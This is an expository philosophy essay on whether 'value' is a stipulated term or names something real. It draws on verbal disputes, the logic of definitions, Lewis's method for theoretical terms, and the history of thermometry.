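# Is value defined by stipulation, or is there a fact about what it is?

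## What is being asked when someone asks what value is

"Value" is an everyday word and also a technical term in philosophy, economics, computer science and neuroscience. Someone who asks what value is may want a meaning for the word, which speakers are partly free to choose. Or they may want to know about a thing the word names, as a chemist wants to know about gold, and in that case an answer can be false however carefully it is worded. People switch between these two questions without noticing. A household thermostat is a good first example for distinguishing them, because nobody disagrees about how one works.

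### A disagreement about a thermostat

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together, such as steel and brass. When the temperature rises by 10 degrees Celsius, a 10-centimetre length of brass grows by about 18 thousandths of a millimetre and the same length of steel by about 12. The layers can't slide along each other, so the strip bends, and its tip moves sideways much further than either metal lengthens. Many manufacturers wind the strip into a coil to make it more sensitive.

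The free end of the coil carries an electrical contact. As the room cools, the coil turns until this contact touches a fixed one, which closes a circuit and starts the heater. As the room warms, the coil turns back and the circuit opens. The dial rotates the post at the centre of the coil, which changes the temperature at which the contacts meet. A small magnet holds them together until the room is a little warmer than when they met, which keeps the heater from running in short bursts.

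Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and turns the heater on at 19 and off at 21. Nora and Piet agree about how its parts work, and they make the same predictions about what it will do if someone opens a window or holds a candle under the casing. Nora says that the thermostat values 20 degrees, and Piet says that it doesn't. What, if anything, do they disagree about?

Someone who asks what value is may be asking only about a word. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. He takes his best-known example from William James. A man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing its front,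 side and back. Once the onlookers separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers adds that the dispute stays verbal even if both sides intend to speak as their community speaks, so that one of them is wrong about English. So Nora might be right about the dictionary definition, and she and Piet would still not have disagreed about the thermostat.

His test for such cases is to ban the word. Nora and Piet may no longer say "values" or any agreed synonym, and they have to look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that their original dispute partly depended on. A variant of the test gives each side's definition its own label. Let "values₁" mean "brings the room back towards 20 degrees after a disturbance", and let "values₂" mean "has the attitude to 20 degrees that a person has when she wants the room warm". If Nora only ever meant values₁ and Piet only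 ever meant values₂, each can accept what the other said.

But Nora may also think that a person who wants the room warm is fundamentally a more complicated mechanism for bringing things back to where they were, and Piet may think this is plainly false. That would be a disagreement about people, which relabelling could not resolve.

Something like this exchange took place between John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", and the philosopher John Searle. McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) credited a simple thermostat with three beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy granted that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and admitted that he had picked the example partly to provoke. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's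 *Hot Air* (2024), Searle called McCarthy's claim his favourite of the exaggerated ones people have made for computers.

McCarthy and Searle both knew how thermostats work. If McCarthy had only been recommending a loose use of "belief", Searle could have objected to little more than his choice of words. But McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person". Searle could deny that without arguing about vocabulary.

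### Four kinds of definition

Nora and Piet might hope to settle the matter by defining "value". Whether that could work depends on the kind of definition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several.

A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning that need not match earlier use. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. This definition cannot be mistaken, and "raimexes are rational" is certain as soon as the word is defined. A speaker may also stipulate a new meaning for an old word, provided she makes clear that she is doing so.

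A dictionary definition reports how people already use a word. "A fortnight is ten days" is incorrect because English speakers use "fortnight" to mean two weeks. Philosophy Pages, an online guide to philosophy, treats such definitions as more or less correct depending on how accurately they capture usage.

An explicative definition, a term that comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, keeps the uses of a word that matter for some purpose and stipulates the rest. For example, mathematicians need ordered pairs, in which (1, 2) differs from (2, 1). Set theorists define the pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. On this definition, (1, 2) is {{1}, {1, 2}} and (2, 1) is {{2}, {1, 2}}, which are different sets. The definition also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which no one had in mind. Set theorists accept this odd consequence because the definition distinguishes pairs by order, as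 they needed it to.

A real definition states what a thing is. John Locke described the idea people attach to the word "gold" as that of a yellow body of a certain weight, malleable and fusible. A chemist seeking a real definition examines the metal rather than the word, and concludes that gold is the element whose atoms have 79 protons. She could have been wrong about that, and no survey of English speakers would have revealed the mistake.

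The same sentence can serve as any of these kinds of definition. An example is "value is whatever an agent's choices maximise". As a stipulation, it cannot be false. As a dictionary entry, it is poor, since English speakers say that a smoker values his health. If an economist offers it as an explication, the test is whether it helps economists. As a real definition, it is a bold claim about what goes on in agents, which evidence could overturn. The encyclopedia notes the same ambiguity in Socrates' question "What is virtue?", which may be a request for a clearer view of how we use the word, or for an account of an ideal that is to some extent independent of that use.

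### Three questions in one

Someone who asks "what is value?" may be asking what meaning to give the word, whether anything in the world fits a given meaning, or whether the thing that fits is what earlier speakers were talking about.

Chalmers has an example from *Moby Dick* that separates these questions. Ishmael, the narrator, insists that the whale is a fish, though he admits that it has lungs and warm blood and that other fish do not. The naturalist Linnaeus would agree about the lungs and the blood, but not that the whale is a fish. Each man can choose which animals to call "fish", but only observation can show whether the sea contains large warm-blooded animals with lungs. There is also a fact about what generations of sailors had been referring to when they said "fish". It may have been anything that lives and swims in the sea, or some natural kind to which whales, as it turned out,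 never belonged. Linnaeus cannot settle which it was by choosing a definition, because the answer depends on the sailors.

Suppose a theorist stipulates that "value" means the one quantity in the brain that determines which option a person takes. She can't be mistaken about this, because she is only saying how she will use the word. But the brain might make choices through several processes that share no common scale, in which case her word would refer to nothing. Even if neuroscientists found the quantity, that wouldn't settle whether a father was talking about it when he said that his daughter values her independence. He might reasonably say that he wasn't, because she still valued her independence during the year when she gave way to everyone.

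Of the three, only the choice of a meaning can be made at will, in the sense that nobody can refute it. People can still choose badly. David Hitchcock, who has written a guide to defining terms, describes someone drafting a labour force survey who must decide which people without paid work count as "unemployed". No definition would be false, but different definitions would produce different unemployment figures. Chalmers makes a similar point about contracts, laws and words like "torture", where what a community agrees to call things may matter a great deal. The choice of what to call "values" also matters somewhat, because saying that a thing has values hints that someone could respect or thwart them.

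In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) describes a common move in philosophy. Someone shows that a dispute is merely verbal, and it then seems right to declare it over. The move is safe if the parties disagreed only about which meaning to choose. But if one of them was also making a claim about what exists, or about what people had been referring to all along, agreeing on the meaning doesn't settle that claim.

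### What different people mean by "value"

Moral philosophers mostly use "value" to mean worth. Aaron Wolf, in *Where the Reasons Come From*, describes values as "goodness and badness of various kinds" and argues that they supply our most basic reasons. For example, heavy traffic is a reason to leave early for the airport only because catching the flight is good in some way. Banning words also works worst for this sense of "value". Two people who disagree about whether knowledge is good in itself, and who may not say "good", "worth", "ought" or anything related, could have no sentences left to disagree over. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and he concedes that running out of words in such a case doesn't show that the dispute was empty.

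When people talk about a particular person's "values", they usually mean what that person cares about, which need not have any worth. A gambler may care only about the next race. *Values*, an introductory page on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they work), describes values in this sense as what an agent is "trying" to achieve. It puts "trying" in quotation marks, presumably because it is unclear how much the word implies. Nora and Piet are quarrelling about values in this sense, and the puzzle about stipulation is hardest here.

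Decision theorists and economists speak of utility, a number attached to each outcome. They use these numbers to handle risk. Suppose an agent can go left, which changes nothing, or right, which leads to a good or a bad outcome with equal chances. Ranking the outcomes (good above neutral, neutral above bad) is not enough to decide which way to go. If the good outcome has utility 10, the neutral one 0 and the bad one −4, going right has an expected utility of 3 and going left has 0, so the agent should go right. If the bad outcome has utility −20 instead, the expected utility of going right is −5, and the agent should go left. *Values* treats such a utility function as an idealisation, and adds that most things we might consider agents will not really have one.

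Neuroeconomists, who study the brain while people make choices, use "subjective value" to mean how much an option is worth to the person choosing. They estimate it from the person's behavior, such as how much she will pay for a snack, and then look for brain activity that rises and falls with the estimate.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns from numerical rewards, the value of a situation is the total reward that the program can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The formula for a state s is:

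V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting from s

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, r₂ the reward at the step after, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, given the program's way of choosing its actions. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that the next step brings a reward of 2 for certain, that the step after it brings 10 or nothing with equal chances, and that the task then ends. With γ at 0.9,

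V(s) = 2 + 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 2 + 4.5 = 6.5

If γ were 0.5, the answer would be 4.5. Whoever sets up the problem chooses the discount factor, and in this example neither choice is the true one.

Computer scientists openly stipulate that value, V(s), is discounted reward. They do not claim that people had always meant this by "value", so a critic who objected that value isn't *really* discounted reward would have misunderstood them. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Sara Aronowitz asks, without disputing the formula, whether the quantities in it are what we already had in mind when we spoke of our values. Recent work that applies reinforcement learning to decision-making suggests that we may represent both the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes, and she argues that identifying our values with either one is incomplete.

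We do seem to have something in mind by "value" that we can get wrong. A woman might work for ten years to become a partner in a law firm, succeed, and then conclude that she never valued the partnership and had wanted what her family admired. She thinks she made a mistake, not that she is now using the word differently. A friend may say that he saw it years ago, or that she is mistaken now and is merely tired. Either way, both will cite evidence, such as what she did with her free weekends.

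Another possible reading is that she did value the partnership at thirty and no longer does at forty, so her values changed and she was never wrong about them. Choosing between the readings assumes that she had values at thirty apart from what she then believed about them. The economist Robin Hanson accepts this. In *Values Are Facts*, he holds that values are just another kind of fact, though perhaps an unusually difficult kind to think about. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, an online essay, defends a stranger position, that we can learn about our values and have beliefs about them much as readers do about a fictional character, even though values aren't physical things. If both are wrong, and nothing about the woman fits the phrase "what she really values", then she wasn't mistaken about her values at thirty and hasn't discovered them at forty.

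## What a stipulated definition settles and what it leaves to the world

Nobody can refute a stipulation, but it can fail to give a word a usable meaning, or include a claim about the world that the person making it didn't notice. Logicians have two tests that catch these mistakes.

### Eliminability and conservativeness

A stipulative definition should give every sentence that contains the new word an equivalent that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this eliminability. Suppose a teacher calls a number "middling" if it is greater than 3 and less than 10. Her pupils can replace "7 is middling" with "7 is greater than 3 and less than 10", either on its own or inside any longer sentence.

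The definition should also be conservative. If the pupils can use it to prove a sentence that doesn't contain "middling", they must have been able to prove that sentence without it. Otherwise people could learn unrelated facts about the world just by choosing what a word means.

A definition can easily fail this test by accident. Suppose the teacher writes that x is middling if x is greater than y and less than 10, but forgets to say what y is. Her pupils may then replace y with any number. If they use 3, then 5 is middling, but if they use 7, it isn't. The definition therefore leads to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

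Division has a different kind of gap. A textbook may define y/x, when x isn't 0, as the number z for which y = x × z. This definition gives no way to rewrite "0/0 = 2" without the division sign, so it doesn't make division fully eliminable. Mathematicians can refuse to count "0/0 = 2" as a sentence, or they can stipulate that dividing by 0 always gives 0. Under that stipulation, 5/0 = 3/0, so two different numbers can give the same result when divided by the same number. This result is a by-product of the stipulation, not a discovery about numbers.

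A stipulated name may refer to nothing. Some nineteenth-century astronomers believed in a planet between Mercury and the Sun, which they called Vulcan, but no such planet exists. In standard logic every name refers to something, so anyone who stipulated that "Vulcan" names the planet inside Mercury's orbit could then prove that there is one. Standard logic therefore lets a description define a name only if someone can already prove that exactly one thing fits the description. Until someone finds the one quantity in the brain that determines a person's choices, the theorist who stipulated that "value" means that quantity may likewise be naming something that doesn't exist.

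### Tonk

The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", to embarrass the view that rules of inference are enough to give a logical word its meaning. The view is plausible for "and". We may infer "A and B" from A together with B, and we may infer either A or B from "A and B", and there seems to be nothing else to know about the word. Prior gave tonk two rules of the same kind:

- from A, infer "A tonk B"
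- from "A tonk B", infer B

The rules for "tonk" let us infer "snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white", and then infer from that that the moon is made of cheese. The same steps work for any two statements, so anything follows from anything.

Nuel Belnap replied that nobody defines a connective from nothing, because we already have some notion of what follows from what. Ertola (2009), in *On Univocal Connectives*, lists the rules Belnap used to describe this notion. Every sentence follows from itself. An inference stays valid when premises are added, reordered or repeated. Inferences can be chained, so whatever follows from our conclusions follows from our premises. These rules don't allow a step from an arbitrary A to an arbitrary B. Tonk allows that step, which doesn't itself contain the word "tonk", so its definition isn't conservative. Belnap concluded that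 Prior had not described a connective.

Belnap also wanted a definition to pick out at most one connective. If "plonk" and "plink" have the same rules, then "A plonk B" and "A plink B" should each follow from the other. Ertola shows that this can fail even for "not". In a weak system called minimal logic, the axioms for "not" hold if it turns truths into falsehoods and falsehoods into truths, as we would expect, but they also hold if every sentence beginning with "not" is true.

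The result of Belnap's test depends on what we start with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition may be conservative when added to one language but not to another. The encyclopedia's entry on *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* also discusses problems with Belnap's proposal that a connective exists if adding it is conservative. But tonk fails the test on any ordinary understanding of what follows from what.

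People can make tonk's mistake with "value" too. Suppose a theorist adopts two rules:

- if a man keeps choosing something, infer that he values it
- if he values something, infer that having it would make him content

She could adopt either rule alone as a stipulation about "values", but together they imply that whatever a man keeps choosing would make him content. That is a claim about human psychology that doesn't contain the word "value", and many smokers are evidence against it.

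### Separating the claim from the convention

Scientists often introduce a word by stating a theory that contains it, without equating it with any older phrase. Geneticists, for example, introduced the word "gene" by describing how genes pass from parents to offspring and what they do in the offspring. Such a theory seems to both define the word and make claims about the world. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) describes a way of separating the definition from the claims, which he adapted from Frank Ramsey and Rudolf Carnap.

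The method starts from words that people understood before the theory was introduced. Earlier philosophers had wanted these to be words for things we can observe, but Lewis allows any words we already understand.

Next we write the theory as one long sentence with the new word in it. If t is the new word, we can write the sentence as T[t]. Here is a small theory of value, where t stands for "value":

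T[t] is the claim that t is an inner state of a person, that reward changes t, that t determines which option she chooses, and that t is what she reports when she says what matters to her.

Now we take out the new word and put a variable in its place, which gives T[x]. Anything that makes T[x] true is a realizer of the theory. The Ramsey sentence is the claim that there is at least one:

∃x T[x] (some inner state does all three jobs)

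Ramsey's observation was that this sentence has exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the full theory. If we want to know what the theory predicts about choices or rewards, we can drop "value" and lose nothing. The Carnap sentence brings the word back:

∃x T[x] → T[t] (if any inner state does all three jobs, value does)

Together, the two sentences are equivalent to the original theory. If something does the three jobs, and value does them if anything does, then value does them.

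The Ramsey sentence could easily be false, and only an investigation of people could show whether it is. But whatever people's brains are like, we can use the word "value" in a way that makes the Carnap sentence true. If no state does all three jobs, the "if" part is false, and logicians count a conditional with a false "if" part as true. If some state does them, we can let "value" name that state, and the sentence is true again. The Carnap sentence therefore rules nothing out, so it is conservative, unlike tonk's rules.

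Carnap proposed that the Ramsey sentence is the factual part of a theory and the Carnap sentence is the convention. A theorist who announces the whole of T[t] as her definition has therefore adopted a convention and also claimed that one state does all three jobs. She can't make that claim true by stipulating it.

### One realizer, none or several

The Carnap sentence doesn't fully settle what the word refers to. If exactly one thing fits the theory, the word names that thing. If nothing fits, the sentence is true however we use the word. Lewis thought that in this case the word should name nothing. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and we now say without hesitation that there is no such thing, rather than that phlogiston is something we have no hope of identifying. If several things fit, the sentence implies that the word names one of them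 but leaves open which.

Lewis replaced it with an explicit definition:

t = the x such that, for every y, T[y] if and only if y = x

Lewis defines t as the only thing that fits the theory. If nothing fits, or more than one thing does, t names nothing. He used a logic that allows empty names, so the definition doesn't imply that anything fits, and it is conservative. It is also eliminable, because we can always replace the word with the description.

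More surprisingly, he held that a word names nothing when several candidates tie. Letting it name one of them would require an arbitrary choice, and he thought that we understand the terms of a true theory without making such choices. He also saw no reason why scientists shouldn't hope that only one thing fits their theory. The theory need not make a second realizer impossible, as long as there isn't one in fact.

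Lewis notes that the more a theory requires, the smaller the risk that several things fit it and the greater the risk that nothing does. Adding a fourth job to the small theory of value makes a tie less likely, but it also raises the risk that "value" refers to nothing.

Under the strict rule, a word names only what fits its theory perfectly, so it will usually name nothing, because most theories contain some mistake. Lewis saw this in 1970 and suggested that a term might name whatever comes nearest to fitting, if it comes near enough. His method can allow this if we define the word by a slightly weaker theory than T, one that things that nearly fit T also fit. He later allowed ties as well, which left it undecided which of several good candidates a word names. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, describes a view of Lewis's that applies the same idea to everything a person believes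 at once. Roughly, the right interpretation of her whole theory is the permissible one that comes closest to making it true.

### Three imagined minds

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) extends the method to the mind. Lewis treats common-sense psychology as a folk theory and the names of mental states as terms it introduces. The small theory of value is common-sense psychology of this sort, and we can apply it to three people.

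Asha has one inner state that plays all three roles. It shifts in favour of singing when her evenings at the choir go well, it determines whether she chooses the choir or overtime, and it produces her answer when a friend asks what she cares about. "Value" names this state on every version of Lewis's account.

Lewis gives a parallel case from physiology. Biologists may introduce some hormones as whatever substances certain cells secrete to regulate certain reactions, without knowing what those substances are made of. If chemists later find that particular compounds do this and that nothing else does, it follows from the definition that the hormones are those compounds. Similarly, if neuroscientists found that state M did all three jobs in Asha and that no other state did, it would follow from this finding and the definition, without any further decision, that value in Asha is M.

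Ben has three states that do one job each. Reward has shaped the first, which strongly favours sweets. The second determines which option he chooses, nearly always the cheapest. The third produces what he says about his life, and he talks mostly about his health. On Lewis's strict version, "value" names nothing in Ben, because no single state does all three jobs.

Allowing near misses doesn't obviously help him. Lewis had a slight weakening of the theory in mind, and a state that does only one of the three jobs isn't a slight miss. Even if one job were enough, all three states would fit the theory equally well, so under the strict rule about ties, "value" would still name nothing. If the deciding state also responded to reward, it would do two of the three jobs, more than any other state. If we counted that as near enough, "value" would name that state, and what Ben said about his health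 would be a mistake about his own values.

The most lenient version allows both the large weakening and the tie, so it doesn't settle which of Ben's three states the word refers to. One natural solution is to call a sentence true if it is true whichever state we pick. If all three states favour seeing his brother, then Ben values seeing him. But "Ben values his health" is true if we pick the state behind his words and false if we pick either of the others, so it is neither true nor false without a further decision. This seems a fair description of Ben. A theorist can choose how lenient to be, but that choice doesn't change what Ben's three states do.

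Carla has no state that does any of the jobs. Reward leaves nothing lasting in her, each of her choices comes from a different passing impulse, and she recites other people's phrases when someone asks what matters to her. On every version of Lewis's account, "value" names nothing in Carla. The word is still meaningful when applied to her, because we know what would have to be true of her for it to name something. Lewis compares such terms to "Santa Claus".

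### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection to Bertrand Russell that threatens the whole method. Russell had held that through physics we can know only the structure of the unobserved world, meaning how its parts are related and not what the parts or relations are in themselves. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about that world except how many parts it has.

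Suppose a theory's only claim is that there are three things and some relation R that holds from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and in no other case. Any three things fit this theory, even a spoon, the Danube and Napoleon's hat. In logic, any list of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so R can be the relation that holds from the spoon to the Danube, from the Danube to the hat, and in no other case. The theory therefore implies only that there are at least three things.

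The same could happen to value if a theorist replaced "value", "reward", "option", "report", "changes" and "decides" with variables. Only a pattern of unspecified relations among unspecified things would remain. A kettle could then be Asha's value, given three other objects and a suitable list of pairs.

Lewis's method avoids this problem as long as the old words keep their meanings. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he responds to a proof by John Winnie that seemed to show that no scientific theory can have only one realizer. Lewis accepts the proof but denies that it applies to his method, because Winnie allows some old words to change their meanings when we apply them to unobserved things. "Bigger than" could then mean something quite different for atoms than for chairs. Lewis sees no reason to allow this. If "bigger than" means the same for both, most of Winnie's extra realizers do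 not fit the theory.

The kettle fails for the same reason. "Reward changes t" means that reward causes a change in t, so a list of pairs is not enough. A good evening at the choir has no effect on the kettle.

This reply depends on having enough old words for causes and other real connections. Lewis grants that someone who defined theoretical terms using only words for observable things might well have trouble with multiple realizers. A theorist whose words for relations are also all new has to add that they stand for natural relations, which exist independently of our lists. Lewis (1983) took up this notion in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. The causal words are enough for the small theory of value.

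### Quine's doubt about convention

W. V. O. Quine doubted that convention and fact can be separated in this way. He started with logic, arguing in 1935 that it can't be true by convention alone. There are infinitely many logical truths, so we couldn't stipulate them one at a time. We would have to lay down general conventions, and we would need logic to work out what followed from them. Fox (2010), in *Quine's Master Argument*, finds this reasoning decisive and sees it as a more general form of Prior's argument about tonk. Gabbay, by contrast, holds in *Proof-Normalisation and Truth by Definition* that inference rules can define the logical connectives and that some sentences are true by definition. Lewis doesn't need to take sides, because logical words such as "if" and "some" are among the old words that his method takes for granted.

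Quine's later doubt applies to Lewis more directly. Quine thought that when a scientist introduces a sentence by stipulation, this is a fact only about how the sentence entered the theory. Scientists then treat it like any other sentence in the theory, and they may give it up if the theory works better without it. Newton defined the quantity of motion, which we now call momentum, as mass times velocity. After Einstein, physicists found that this product isn't conserved when fast particles collide. They kept the law that momentum is conserved and gave up the formula, although it had been the definition, and few of them would have said that they were now talking about a different quantity.

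Something similar could happen with value. Suppose neuroscientists found a state that determines which options people choose and shapes what they say matters to them, but found that reward no longer changes it after childhood. One neuroscientist might say that reward doesn't change adults' values after all, and another that adults have no values. According to Quine, there may be nothing in their earlier practice that shows which of them has kept to the convention.

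Lewis saw that if a term's meaning follows the current version of its theory, then meanings change all the time without anyone noticing, and two physicists who disagree slightly about some constant mean different things by their words. If a term instead keeps the meaning it had when someone introduced it, a historian of physics may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis thought that either view could be defended despite its problems, but he hoped that the truth lay in between and admitted that he didn't know what such a view would look like.

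Lewis had a partial answer to a doubt like Quine's. He thought that which convention people follow is an empirical question. To decide between his definition and Carnap's, we would find out what people would say if they came to believe that several things fitted a theory. If they would call the theory false, they follow Lewis's convention, and if they would call it true, they follow Carnap's. If they couldn't say, their habits don't settle the matter, and the two definitions are rival proposals for tidying up the language.

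If the two neuroscientists took the same test, it might well show that they had never had a settled convention, and Quine would then be right about them. But they would still agree that one state does two of the jobs in adults and that reward no longer changes it. Once they choose a version of the theory, logic determines the line between its Ramsey sentence and its Carnap sentence, and whether the Ramsey sentence is true depends on people's brains.

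Quine's doubt is harder to answer for the everyday word "value". The theorist with her three jobs can say when she introduced her term and what theory she had in mind, but nobody introduced the everyday word by stating a theory. The father who says his daughter values her independence has probably never thought about inner states that respond to reward.

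## How a term can refer to something its users do not yet understand

The father may be referring to something when he says that his daughter values her independence, even without a theory of value. Physicists measured temperature for more than two centuries before they could say what it was, and in that time they argued about it and corrected one another's mistakes.

### Learning to measure temperature

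A block of metal and a block of wood left outside overnight in winter have the same temperature, but the metal feels colder. How warm a thing feels depends on its temperature, material and texture, and on the warmth of the hand. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that nobody had separated temperature from felt warmth before the first thermometers appeared in the early 1600s. People thought thermometers measured how warm things felt, which caused no trouble when they compared two glasses of water or the breath of two patients. Then the readings began to conflict with what they felt. Galileo's friend Sagredo reported in 1615 that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder. In 1710 someone blew air at a thermometer with a bellows that had stood beside it for hours, and the reading didn't change, although moving air feels cool.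 Norsen thinks people formed the concept of temperature by working through puzzles like these.

They still had to find out whether their thermometers were accurate. If we read temperature from a column of mercury, we assume that equal rises in temperature lengthen the column by equal amounts. To check this, we would have to compare the column's length with the temperature, and for that we need a thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, states the problem generally. We infer a quantity X that we can't observe from an observable quantity Y, using a law X = f(Y), but we can't test the law without already knowing values of X.

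The problem was practical, because different liquids gave different readings. Suppose we mark several thermometers 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26. Although we chose the two fixed points and the hundred degrees, we discovered the difference between the liquids, and no choice of fixed points would remove it.

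In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the circularity by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, mixed in an insulated vessel, must reach a temperature exactly halfway between the two. On his scale water boiled at 80, so the halfway point was 40. His mercury thermometer read 38.6 in the mixture, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had given it to us for making thermometers.

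De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any starting temperature. John Dalton denied this in 1808 and argued that De Luc's mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, who started from a rival theory of heat, had argued that they were cooler. To settle the matter, someone would have had to measure how much heat water takes up per degree at various temperatures, using a thermometer that all three trusted.

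In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault thought that a good type of thermometer must at least give the same reading as others of its type in the same circumstances. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When his air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers did much better. Regnault filled two with air at different densities and heated them together to about 340 degrees, and their readings never differed by more than about 0.3 degrees.

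Regnault's test assumes that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value, and holds that neither logic nor experience can justify it. Regnault assumed very little else. He used a mercury thermometer inside his apparatus to find the temperature of the air in some narrow connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error in that reading hardly mattered.

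Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals, which doesn't make it correct. The NYU notes point out that he had not shown that air expands evenly with temperature. When he compared an air thermometer with one filled with a sulphurous gas, they differed by almost 3 degrees near 320. So Regnault discovered that air thermometers agree with one another, and he chose to treat air as the standard.

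William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that didn't depend on any particular substance. He found one in the theory of heat engines. An engine takes heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and passes the rest to something cold. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that all reversible engines (ideal engines that could run equally well backwards) get the same work from the same heat when they run between the same two temperatures, whether they contain steam, air or anything else. Kelvin eventually defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given out:

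T(hot) / T(cold) = Q(in) / Q(out)

A reversible engine running between boiling water and melting ice would give out 273 joules of heat for every 373 it took in, and turn the other 100 into work. If we keep a hundred degrees between the two points, boiling water must be at 373 and melting ice at 273.

Kelvin first proposed a different scale, in 1848, on which each degree would yield the same amount of work from a unit of heat. That scale varies as the logarithm of his later one, so absolute zero lies infinitely far down. Neither scale is false, and they always agree about which of two things is hotter. Kelvin's choice of scale did not affect the fact that all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures are equally efficient, whatever substance they contain. He and James Joule also measured how gases change temperature when forced through a porous plug, which let him calculate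 how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale. The error is a small fraction of a degree between freezing and boiling, so Regnault's standard had been very nearly right by a measure he didn't have.

### Bridgman's alternative

Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, would have described this history differently. He produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke. He had to devise new ways of measuring pressure, and he began to wonder what justified saying that they all measured the same thing.

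In 1927 Bridgman argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which we measure it. We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light. According to Bridgman, these are two concepts of length, and strictly we should have two words. He allowed scientists to keep one word if both methods give the same numbers wherever both can be used, but only for convenience. This view became known as operationalism.

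If he was right, Regnault's crystal and ordinary glass thermometers measured different quantities, and their readings of 360.5 and 354 conflicted no more than a man's height and weight do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) gives the main objection, which Donald Gillies emphasised: if a method of measurement defines its concept, the method is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it is a good one. Regnault and Kelvin asked this question and got informative answers.

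Boyd (1988) points out in *How to Be a Moral Realist* that scientists often change how they measure a quantity in response to a new theory, and that their work then improves. This is hard to understand if each procedure defines a separate concept, but easy to understand if the old and new procedures detect the same quantity and the new one does it better.

Bridgman still had a point that someone who claims two procedures measure one thing should have to demonstrate it, and people who study minds have good reason to remember this. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since they were last fed. A sick rat may go a day without food and not be hungry. Tolman could accept this because he never denied that hunger was also a feeling, and he used the hours only to measure it. Someone who took the hours to be the whole meaning of "hunger" would have to call the sick rat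 very hungry. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

### Kripke, Putnam and Twin Earth

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed an explanation of how "temperature" could have named a quantity that no one had yet described correctly. Their explanation is now known as the causal theory of reference.

Kripke began with people's names. Most of us know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose he had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. When we say "Gödel", we would still be talking about Gödel, but we would be wrong about him. If the name meant "whoever proved the theorem", we would be talking about Schmidt instead. Kripke thought the name, as we use it, refers to Gödel through a chain of speakers, each of whom learned it from another,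 going back to the people who named him as a baby.

Putnam applied the idea to substances. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and which people there call "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and everyone would have described them in the same words. Yet Putnam held that people on Earth were talking about H₂O and people on Twin Earth about XYZ, because those were the liquids they had learned the word from. Someone in London in 1750 who called a bottle of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, though no one could have detected the mistake for decades.

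A causal chain isn't quite enough to fix what a term refers to, because the people at the start of it were in contact with many kinds at once. The first samples of water were also samples of liquid and of things one can drink. The same difficulty arises for temperature. We can define "temperature*" as equal to temperature up to 400 degrees, and to temperature plus 50 above that. Regnault compared his thermometers only up to about 350 degrees, so his readings fitted both quantities. We still need to explain why he was measuring temperature rather than temperature*, and why someone who later read 500 in an oven at 450 degrees had made an error.

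David Lewis's answer is that when several properties fit the way people use a word about equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. Natural properties are the ones that mark real similarities between things. He thought the most natural are those of basic physics, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms have to be. Two ovens at 390 and 410 degrees are alike in a way that the definition of temperature* ignores, so Regnault was measuring temperature rather than temperature*.

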